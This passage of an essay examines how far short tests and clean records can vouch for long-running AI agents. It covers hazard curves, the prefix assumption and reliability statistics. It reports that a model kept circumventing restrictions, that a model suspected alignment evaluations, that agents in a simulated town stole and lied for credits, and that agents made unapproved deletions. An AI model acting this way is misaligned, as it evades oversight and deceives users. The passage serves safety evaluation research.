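Suppose that at every length, half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent has a constant hazard on each kind, with a 10% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work on an easy task and a 90% chance on a hard one.

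On one-hour tasks, the average success rate is (90% + 10%)/2 = 50%. On two-hour tasks, the agent succeeds on 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, which averages 41%. On three-hour tasks, the average is 36.5%. These averages imply that half of all runs fail in the first hour, 18% of the remainder in the second and 11% of the remainder in the third. The hazard appears to fall steeply because a growing share of the surviving runs are on easy tasks.

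The apparent hazard can fall even when the real hazard rises on every task. Suppose the hazard rises from 10% in the first hour to 20% in the second on easy tasks, and from 90% to 95% on hard ones. The agent then succeeds on 72% of easy two-hour tasks and 0.5% of hard ones, an average of about 36%, so the apparent hazard falls from 50% in the first hour to 27.5% in the second.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and Zhao proves that the later fits can't rule it out. With only two kinds of task, the apparent hazard would eventually rise again. But if difficulty varies in a suitable way across tasks, a constant hazard within each task gives exactly METR's curve for any β up to 1, and so does a hazard that rises in proportion to any power of time. The same is true of the Weibull curves with κ below 1. More tasks or more precise human times wouldn't help distinguish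 the competing explanations, because they predict the same curve.

In Zhao's model, the cumulative hazard on each task grows in proportion to $t^k$, so the hazard rises during the task if k is above 1. The fitted β or κ is a lower limit on k. A β above 1 would therefore imply that the hazard rises, but a β of 1 or less would leave open whether it does.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same task help separate differences between tasks from changes within them. In the example with constant hazards, the agent's success rate on one-hour tasks is 50%. If every task had a 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed on both of two runs of the same task 25% of the time. But the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, so it succeeds on both runs (81% + 1%)/2 = 41% of the time.

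This is also the success rate on two-hour tasks, because with a constant hazard the second hour is as difficult as the first. In the example with rising hazards, the agent still succeeds in both of two attempts at one-hour tasks 41% of the time, but it completes only 36% of two-hour tasks. If the hazard instead fell in the second hour, the agent would complete a two-hour task more often than it would succeed in both one-hour attempts.

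Zhao turns this comparison into an estimate. Let $m_2(t)$ be the probability that two runs of a task of length t both succeed. In Zhao's model,

$$m_2(t)=S(2^{1/k}\,t).$$

Two successes in a row on a task are as likely as one success on a task twice as long if k = 1, but only 1.41 times as long if k = 2. The formula holds only if the runs are independent given the task and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

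In METR's data, success rates differ a lot from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

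Suppose GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the third of tasks where its results were mixed. Counting the third where it always succeeded, its success rate in a single run, often called pass@1, would be 50%. If it repeated one randomly chosen task four times, the probability of four successes would be 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/16, or about 35%. If it got a new random task each time, the probability would be about 6%. An agent used repeatedly for a job it has always done well might go on succeeding for a very long time.

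Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría used METR's data to calculate the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. Zhao reports that this length was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. At that ratio, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row on tasks of a little under 7 hours. A constant hazard in Zhao's model would give a ratio of 4. The observed ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which suggests that the hazard rises within tasks.

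Zhao's own analysis of METR's data also found no sign of a falling hazard. In the older of METR's two data releases, the intervals for k lay entirely above 1 for all five models with a horizon of at least 100 minutes. In the newer release, this was true of nine of the ten such models, but of none when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, so the evidence for a rising hazard is fragile. An anonymous paper under review in late 2026 reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, and describes the falling hazard as an artefact of pooling tasks.

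### The prefix assumption

So far we have treated a two-hour task as a one-hour task with another hour added at the end. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It requires an agent to do the first steps of a long task as well as it would if those steps were the whole task.

Write $P(s\mid c)$ for the probability that an agent with a task of c steps gets the first s steps right. The prefix assumption is that, for any two lengths c and c′,

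$$P(s\mid c)=P(s\mid c')\quad\text{for every } s\le \min(c,c').$$

This is the earlier consistency condition, applied to assignments of different lengths. If a developer gives an agent 48 messages to sort and secretly stops it after 24, the condition holds automatically. But giving the agent only 24 messages changes what it sees from the start, so it may act differently from the first step. The two assignments produce separate probability distributions, and probability theory doesn't require them to agree.

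Final scores usually can't show that the prefix assumption has failed. Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 60% of 48-step tasks. It may get the first half of a 48-step task right 90% of the time and, when it does, complete the second half two-thirds of the time. Or the longer task may reduce its success on the first half to 70%, and it then completes the second half in 86% of those cases. Both explanations give a final score of 60%.

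Zhao proves that this problem is general. If an agent's chance of success on each task falls as the task gets longer, there is always a model that satisfies the prefix assumption and predicts the same final scores. Final scores can contradict the assumption only in special cases, such as when an agent does better on longer tasks. They can also do so when the average stays the same. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of the 24-step tasks and never on the other half, but succeeds half the time on every 48-step task. The average is 50% at both lengths, but two runs on the same task both succeed 50% of the time at 24 steps and 25% of the time at 48. Some tasks must then have become easier when they got longer, which the assumption rules out.

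The evidence for a rising hazard in METR's data depends on this assumption too. Another explanation is that long tasks are harder for the agent from the first minute, perhaps because they come with more files and longer instructions. METR's data fit both explanations, because each task has only one length and METR scores only the result.

### Testing the same steps at two lengths

To test the assumption, Zhao gave language models a chain of simple arithmetic steps. The model receives a starting number and two lists, a and b. At each step it multiplies the previous result by the next number in list a and adds the next number in list b. Every result is between 0 and 9. A 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task, so any difference in accuracy on those 24 steps must come from the length of the task assigned.

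In the first experiment, the model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task had 48 steps. Accuracy was lower on the longer version for 65 chains, the same for 18 and higher for 17. In further comparisons with new chains, accuracy fell by between 9.5 and 14 percentage points.

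Zhao tested a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at lengths of 48 and 96 because it was better at the task. Its accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the 96-step runs than in the 48-step runs. In 69 of the 800 longer runs, the model gave no readable answer, which counted as a failure. If all 69 were counted as correct on the first 48 steps, the drop would still be at least 22.8 points.

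For Qwen3-8B, the longer task raised the failure rate mostly near step 24. With its developers' recommended settings, the failure rate over the first 18 steps was almost the same whether the task ended at step 24 or continued to step 48. On steps 19 to 24, it was 1.8% in the shorter task and 13.4% in the longer one. Checking only the first few steps would have missed the effect. In gpt-oss-20b, the effect started well before the end of the shorter task.

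Zhao then changed the prompt in three stages to find the cause. The first added a sentence asking the model to output only the first half of the values, which was all there was to output in the short version. The second doubled the length of the lists but still asked for only the first half. The third removed the added sentence and asked for all the values. The table shows how much each change reduced accuracy on the shared steps, in percentage points.

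| Change to the prompt | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Doubling the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for all the values | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer lists contributed most to the effect for both models. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far fewer than researchers usually use to study how long inputs impair models. The longer lists also led the model to write 42% more, so its mistakes may have come from finding the right entry or from the longer reasoning that followed. Asking for more values had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B but a substantial one on gpt-oss-20b.

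These results fit other work that Zhao discusses. Li and colleagues (2026) found that models are less accurate on each of several independent problems when given them all at once, and suggested that models ration their reasoning. Zhao's chains don't show this rationing, since Qwen3-8B wrote more per step on the longer version. But when the sums were independent, the model wrote less per sum on the longer version and was also slightly less accurate.

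### The second half of a run

The same experiments can be checked for a rising hazard without the prefix assumption by comparing the two halves of a single run. If the second 24 steps of a 48-step task were no harder than the first 24, the probability of getting all 48 right would be at least the square of the probability of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, the probability of getting all 48 right was on average 49.5 percentage points below that square. For gpt-oss-20b on 96-step tasks, the corresponding gap was 13.2 points.

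So failures did accumulate faster in the second half, at least on some of the chains. Harder sums don't explain this, because when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its failure rate fell back to between 1.4% and 4.6% per block of six steps, about the same as on an ordinary 24-step task. An agent might therefore do better if its developer divided a long job into short ones with a fresh start for each. But someone or something would have to check the value passed from one part to the next, since an error there would ruin everything after it.

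Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also scored models step by step. They gave the models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering did not.

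That effect can't change the hazard, which concerns only the first failure, but it matters when an agent continues after a mistake, as one in indefinite operation usually will. If one error makes the next more likely, an agent with a low hazard may still do a lot of damage after its first failure.

Sinha and colleagues also point out that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. With a constant hazard, an agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and 693 steps if it gets each right 99.9% of the time. That improvement would look negligible in a test of single steps.

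### From short assignments to long ones

Zhao's experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not how often it fails for agents in practice. They used two fairly small open models and one kind of artificial problem, with no tools and no environment to act in. The strongest models of late 2026 might complete all 96 steps without an error. It is also unclear how "twice as many steps" translates into human time, or whether METR's longer tasks begin with anything like its shorter ones.

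This effect is worrying for anyone who wants to leave an agent running. If longer assignments make even the early steps less reliable, multiplying success rates from short assignments gives too optimistic a forecast. For example, an 87% success rate on 24-step tasks suggests a rate of about 76% on 48-step tasks, or somewhat more if some chains are easier than others. Qwen3-8B's success rate on 48-step tasks had already fallen below that forecast by step 24.

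A tester can avoid this error by giving the agent the full assignment, with all its files and instructions, and recording whether its work is still correct at several checkpoints fixed in advance. Zhao notes that benchmarks with repeated runs could do this with little extra effort. The results up to each checkpoint then describe the beginning of the long run, but they don't determine the hazard after the last checkpoint.

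## How far can a clean test record vouch for future operation?

Suppose a developer tests the email agent in 3,000 separate runs, each covering a day's work on an inbox, and the agent never makes an unapproved deletion. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability p of a failure, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^3,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, and lower for any higher p. The developer can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.1% per run at the 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after n clean runs is about 3/n.

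If an agent's failure rate is at the upper limit of 0.1%, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in its next 1,000 runs. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 58,000 clean test runs. By this method, a test has to be about 58 times as long as the operation it covers, so no test is long enough to cover indefinite operation.

The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above 0.1% would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, not that the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% probability. If a developer tests 20 versions of the agent, each with a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one has a clean record.

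### Failure rates too low to measure

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

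In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such a system. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, testing one copy would take over 1.1 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

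Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. To reach the required reliability on that trend, testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

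Engineers also tried having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together roughly once in 10 billion hours. But if they share a weakness, they might fail together once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. A developer who adds a second language model to check the email agent's deletions has the same problem, because multiplying the two models' error rates is justified only if they rarely make mistakes on the same emails.

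Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that its basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but other doubts became more important, such as whether the software that runs and scores the tests is correct. If the scoring software doesn't detect when the agent deletes messages by an unusual route, a million clean runs are no better than a thousand at ruling out such deletions.

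### Predicting the next runs

The user of the email agent would rather know the probability that its next m runs will be clean. The developer can calculate this with Bayesian inference by choosing a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test. With the uniform prior used earlier for an unknown hazard, in which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability that m more runs are clean after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean runs, the probability is 75% for the next 1,000, about 50% for the next 3,000 and 3% for the next 100,000, and it goes to zero as m grows.

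Littlewood and Strigini reached nearly the same formula for continuous time, starting from a different prior meant to represent ignorance. By this formula, a system that has worked for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of working for another 1,000. Someone who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, has to more or less believe the claim before testing begins.

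As before, giving some weight to a failure rate of exactly zero changes the forecast completely. If that weight is 10% and the other 90% is spread evenly, the probability after 999 clean runs that the agent can never fail is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9/1000}\approx 0.99.$$

This is also a lower bound on the probability that the agent gets through any number of further runs. A fairly short test seems to give a guarantee for indefinite operation.

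Most of the increase comes from the prior on how often agents that can fail do so. If all failure rates are equally likely, these agents fail half the time on average, so nearly all of them would fail the test. If they instead failed once in 100,000 runs, the same 999 clean runs would raise the probability that the agent can never fail from 10% to just 10.1%. Test results can't show which prior is right, because agents that never fail and agents that hardly ever fail both pass the test. The developer needs an argument about how the agent works, for example that separate software blocks every deletion that lacks a recorded approval.

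### Assuming the worst prior

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids relying on a prior that nobody can defend. The assessor states only the beliefs they have evidence for, then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst forecast. Researchers at City University in London and their colleagues have developed it since 2011, mainly for systems such as nuclear shutdown software and self-driving cars.

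Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, studied the case where the assessor states only the probability P that the software is free of faults. They proved that the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate q. After n clean runs, the probability that the next m are clean is then

$$\frac{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{n+m}}{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{n}}.$$

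A few clean runs are enough to rule out a q close to 1, and software with a q close to 0 will hardly ever fail. The worst value lies in between, where a faulty system could easily have passed the test and is still likely to fail soon. With P = 10% and 999 clean runs, the worst q for a forecast covering the next 999 runs is about 1 in 700.

If the future period is as long as the test, the minimum of this formula is 2√P/(1 + √P). For P = 10% this is 48%, compared with 99.6% under a uniform prior, which makes all the faulty rates equally likely. Strigini and Povyakalo call the uniform prior's apparent caution "deceptive" because its predictions are pessimistic before the test but very optimistic after a few clean runs. The table gives the worst-case probability of no failure for future periods of different lengths.

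| Prior probability of no faults | A tenth as long as the test | As long as the test | 10 times as long | 100 times as long | Endless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 48% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| 50% | 97% | 83% | 60% | 52% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97% | 93% | 91% | 90% |

A clean test record helps a lot in predicting the near future, but the worst-case forecast for indefinite operation is exactly what the assessor believed before the test.

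Assessors who can defend more detailed beliefs get better forecasts. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for beliefs about any number of ranges of failure rates. Suppose an assessor assigns a 10% probability to a failure rate of zero, 10% to rates above zero and up to 1 in 1,000, and 80% to higher rates. After 10,000 clean runs, the higher rates are practically ruled out. By their formula, the worst-case probability that the software never fails has then risen from 10% to 50%, but more clean runs can't raise it further, because no amount of testing can distinguish a rate of zero from rates arbitrarily close to zero.

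This caution requires many more clean runs. With the uniform prior, 4,602 clean runs are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 are clean. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the assessor commits only to the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and needs 46,861 clean runs to reach the same 99%.

### One stage at a time

An assessor can also forecast future operation one period at a time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that this explains how aircraft certification works in practice. A new type of aircraft might make 1,000 test flights, while the whole fleet will eventually make 100 million or more. The tests can't support a forecast for all those flights, but they may support one for a small fleet over its first six months. If those months go well, they provide the evidence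 for a forecast for a larger fleet over the next six.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose a method for managing the roll-out of new systems. The method ties each stage of deployment to a conservative forecast over a finite period, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

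Even when the forecast for each stage is good, the forecast for all the stages together can be poor. With the uniform prior, if each stage doubles the total number of runs, the agent has about a 50% chance of getting through the next stage without a failure, however many stages it has already completed. Its chance of getting through the next ten is about 1 in 1,000. Testing in stages is a sensible way to decide whether to continue, but whoever is exposed to the system during a stage still bears that stage's risk.

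### Objections to the conservative approach

One objection is that a single failure destroys the argument. The failure shows that the software has a fault, and if the assessor has no other beliefs about its failure rate, the worst case is that it fails nearly every time. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is appropriate, because people normally take a supposedly faultless product out of service and investigate when it fails, and the repaired version needs a new argument. This makes sense for a reactor's shutdown system, but less so for an email agent that users expect to make occasional mistakes. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor with more detailed beliefs can keep some confidence after a failure, though not confidence in indefinite operation.

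I have more sympathy with the objection that the method just moves the problem into P.

The assessor needs a basis for that number, and a good record with earlier products is a weak one. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which an assessor who starts with no opinion about a development method, and then sees it succeed eight times out of eight, would give it only a 90% chance of succeeding again.

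Even a small chance that a safety assessment is wrong can dominate the risk. In an example from Strigini (2025), 90% of new airliner models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, but the other 10% turn out to have a probability of 1 in 100. A passenger on a newly certified model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, nearly all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong such assessments can be.

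It is also unclear whether P can be much above zero for an AI agent. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, and they have in mind systems simple enough to achieve it. A language model that reads whatever strangers send it is not that simple, but a small program that blocks deletions without a recorded approval might be. A developer could therefore reasonably claim a high P for that one rule and a P near zero for the agent's other behaviour.

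The calculations also assume that the runs are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that if an assessor doubts this, clean results can eventually reduce confidence in the system. For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an agent's failures are independent and occur once in 10,000 runs on average. The alternative is that the agent fails in 10% of runs over the long term, but its failures come in long spells, separated by failure-free spells that last a million runs on average. The first clean run raises the assessor's confidence in the low failure rate to 91%, but that confidence falls to 79% after 10,000 clean runs and to 7% after 50,000. It falls because an agent with independent failures at that rate would rarely get through 50,000 runs without failing, while an agent in a failure-free spell easily could.

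### Checking the record as often as one likes

The rule of three assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance, but someone who leaves an agent running will want to check its record repeatedly. Repeated checks don't make the rule less reliable while the record is clean. The upper limit of 3/n is wrong only if an agent with failure rate p completes its first 3/p runs without a failure, and the chance of that is 5% however often anyone checks.

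A developer who restarts the count after each failure and waits for 3,000 clean runs in a row will eventually get them, even from an agent that fails once in 500 runs. Under a more cautious rule by Littlewood and Wright, which Salako and Muhammad cite, the developer keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the repair changed nothing. A test that would have needed 4,602 clean runs then needs 9,229 runs in total after one failure.

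A confidence sequence solves the general problem by giving a new limit after every run, with at least a 95% probability that all of these limits are correct. It can be built by placing an imaginary bet against each possible failure rate p. Each bet starts at 1. After each run, its value is the probability of the record averaged over all failure rates from 0 to 1, divided by the probability of the record if the rate is p. If p is the true rate, this value stays the same on average from run to run, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore rule out any p whose bet reaches 20.

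After n clean runs, the value of the bet is

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)(1-p)^n}.$$

This gives an upper limit of about 0.37% after 3,000 clean runs, compared with 0.1% from the rule of three. After 300,000 clean runs it is about 0.005%. The limits are higher than the rule of three's because they allow the developer to check after every run and stop or continue for any reason.

Confidence sequences can be updated after every run, but they don't predict how the agent will perform later. The one above assumes a constant failure rate. Other versions let the rate vary, but they bound only its average over the runs so far, and that bound can be correct today even if the agent gets worse tomorrow. Even with a constant rate, the upper bound stays above zero after any number of clean runs, so it never rules out a rate that makes eventual failure certain.

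### Forecasting from near misses

A record of passes and failures leaves out how close the agent came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the missing information to forecast what a model would do over many more queries than they had tested. For each test query, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, however small, which they call the query's elicitation probability.

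Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) shrinks roughly as a power of n, so they fitted this relationship to the ten highest values in a test and extrapolated to larger n. Suppose one query in 100 exceeds a probability of 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 exceeds 1 in 10,000. Then −log Q(n) has shrunk by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in n, one query in 10,000 will exceed about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 will exceed about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have shown no failures.

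In one study, researchers sent Claude models 100 to 1,000 requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used the results to forecast the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the harmful output. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were large.

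Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different standing instructions from a developer would lead a model to choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as answers that avoid shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer across instructions were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not.

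This improves on counting failures, but the forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the tests and concerned single answers instead of long runs. The formula also makes the highest elicitation probability approach 1 as the number of queries grows. Like the success curves fitted to METR's tasks, it assumes an answer about endless operation, so it can't provide evidence for one. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, and say they did not study what happens when the two differ.

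### When operation differs from the test

A small change in the mix of inputs can make a clean record much less informative. Suppose that 30 of the developer's 3,000 test runs included an email written to trick the agent. An agent that fails in 9.5% of such runs, and in no others, has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. Its expected failure rate on the test's mix of inputs is 0.095% per run, close to the 0.1% limit given by the rule of three. If one run in ten includes such an email after deployment, the agent's failure rate rises tenfold, to 0.95%. Bishop and Povyakalo show how to adjust the limit when the test and operation have different mixes of inputs in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. The adjustment requires knowing the new mix, which is difficult if attackers can change it.

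Evidence from one setting still has some value in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that has completed 200 scenarios in a new setting without failure. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises the conservative confidence in the vehicle from 84% to 90%. Further evidence from the old setting adds very little, because the assessor's prior beliefs about the vehicle and about how the two settings compare limit how high the confidence can go.

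An agent's own history can also take it outside the conditions of the test. If each of the 3,000 test runs lasts one day and starts with an empty memory, the record covers only first days. It gives little evidence about day 200, when the agent is working from months of its own notes, some of them perhaps wrong. Butler and Finelli noted in 1993 that if the failure rate changes over time, testers would have to put the system into a typical state for each point in its life and test it there. This is already a lot of extra work for software that flies a plane for ten hours, and an agent with no planned end will always have later states that nobody has tested.

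The agent may also notice that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that considers this may not behave differently, but a clean record can't rule out that it does. If the email agent had the same suspicion in 96% of its 3,000 test runs and never misbehaved when it did, only the other 120 runs would show how it behaves without that suspicion. The rule of three would then allow a failure rate of up to 2.5% per run in ordinary use, 25 times the limit the full record seemed to support.

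## What have long runs of AI agents shown that short tests missed?

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model designed to work by itself for very long periods had behaved in ways that its pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. The model, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, was in limited, monitored use inside the company at the time. In the incidents that OpenAI describes, it kept looking for ways around restrictions that blocked its goal, where earlier models had given up and gone back to the user. OpenAI then paused access to the model.

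OpenAI then turned the incidents into new evaluations, and found that better results on these led to safer behaviour in use. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. After it trained the model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of single actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user.

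To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

This evidence comes from real work and is unflattering to OpenAI, which published it. But OpenAI doesn't say how many runs there were, how often they went wrong or how much the training helped. The replays tested the safeguards on the kind of failure that had prompted them, and the model didn't always attempt the same thing again. OpenAI also doesn't report giving the model the same work at two lengths, which a test of the prefix assumption would require, so readers can't separate the effect of length from that of a new and more capable model.

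### Four effects of a longer run

Suppose the email agent passes a 1,000-step test and then makes an unapproved deletion at step 8,000 of a real run. The extra length could have contributed in at least four ways:

- It gave the agent more chances for a rare act. With a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a deletion is 9.5% in 1,000 steps and 55% in 8,000, although nothing about the agent has changed.
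- The agent forgot its instructions. The user stated the approval rule thousands of steps ago, and it no longer affects what the agent does.
- Context or memory accumulated. The agent's history now contains its own mistakes, inaccurate notes or messages from other agents, and these push it towards deleting.
- The agent persisted after an obstacle. The user didn't answer a request for approval, and the agent kept trying until it found another way to clear the inbox.

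Eight separate tests of 1,000 steps are as likely to expose a rare act as one test of 8,000 steps. But all eight could miss the effects of forgetting and accumulated context, because each starts with a fresh instruction and an empty history. A short test can expose persistence if it includes an obstacle and gives the agent enough time to keep trying.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents could trade, keep diaries, pass laws by vote and use more than 120 tools, a few of which let them steal, hit each other or burn down buildings. The rules forbade all three, and every town had the same rules and starting conditions. An agent died if it ran out of energy or the others voted to remove it. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed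 the four models.

All ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents survived, and none committed theft, violence or arson. All ten Gemini 3 Flash agents also survived, but they kept committing these violations until the end. Violations rose rapidly among the Grok 4.1 Fast agents, and all of them were dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents rarely broke the rules, but they didn't coordinate either, and none survived. In the mixed town, three agents survived. The table shows the percentage of each model's actions that were violations.

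| Model | Town with one model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Claude's 0.04% violation rate in the mixed town comes from three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. At that rate, a test of 100 actions would show a violation less than 4% of the time, so a long run was probably needed to see one at all. Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents adopt the norms of those around them, which would be a case of accumulated context. Grok's rate was much lower in the mixed town than in the Grok town, which fits this explanation better than Claude's three violations do. But the Grok town lasted less than a third as long, so the two Grok rates also cover different stages of a run.

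The Claude town is the best example here of agents keeping within explicit limits for weeks, but it did less well on honesty. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against a ledger and confirmed 18 cases in which an agent in the Claude town begged for credits by claiming to have none when it still had some. This was the highest number in any town, compared with 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town. The Claude and Grok towns were closer in cases per day, with 1.2 in the Claude town over 15 days and at least one in the Grok town before it died out.

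The towns' violation counts diverged within the first week, and by then their eventual outcomes were largely settled. A one-week test, unlike a one-hour test, would therefore have revealed most of what the full 15 days did. In the mixed town, however, violations rose quickly and then levelled off, so a forecast from the first few days would have been much too high.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say that the broad outcomes were consistent, but their figures come from one representative run per town. They also used cheaper models rather than each developer's best. Agents in the same town influence each other, so ten of them are closer to one observation than to ten. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations, while the third committed three.

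### When the risk is highest at the start

Longer runs don't always become riskier. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. Agents could claim the smaller reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for the larger one. The paper used survival analysis to study when agents first claimed the smaller reward, across 84,540 runs from eight models with varying personas and instructions.

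On average across the conditions, 6.2% of agents claimed the reward at the first step, and 17.6% had claimed it by the end. Agents that had not yet claimed it therefore had an average chance of only about 0.7% of doing so at each of the other 19 steps. If the first-step rate had held for all 20 steps, 28% of agents would have held out, but 82% did.

The hazard differed a lot between models. It was low and nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second peak late in the run, which a test of the first few steps would have missed. Some of the fall in the average hazard must come from mixing different conditions, as happens when easy and hard tasks are mixed. At any given step, the odds of claiming the reward were 8.65 times as high for agents with a child's persona as for those with an adult's,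 so the most impatient agents dropped out early.

The agents that gave in late wrote about fatigue more often, and it accounted for 19.7% of the explanations in the last six steps. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were probably reproducing the way people talk about waiting, and doubt that anything in the models was running down. The experiment is useful mainly for showing that hazards can have very different shapes. The models were old, the task was artificial, and claiming early broke no rule. The agents also knew that the run would last 20 steps, so their late behaviour is a poor guide to a run with no planned end.

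### Forgotten instructions

The best evidence that agents forget their instructions is OpenAI's finding that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This training shouldn't have helped much if forgetting had played no part in the failures. Forgetting could also explain why the email agent in Shen and colleagues' example deleted messages after a change of subject.
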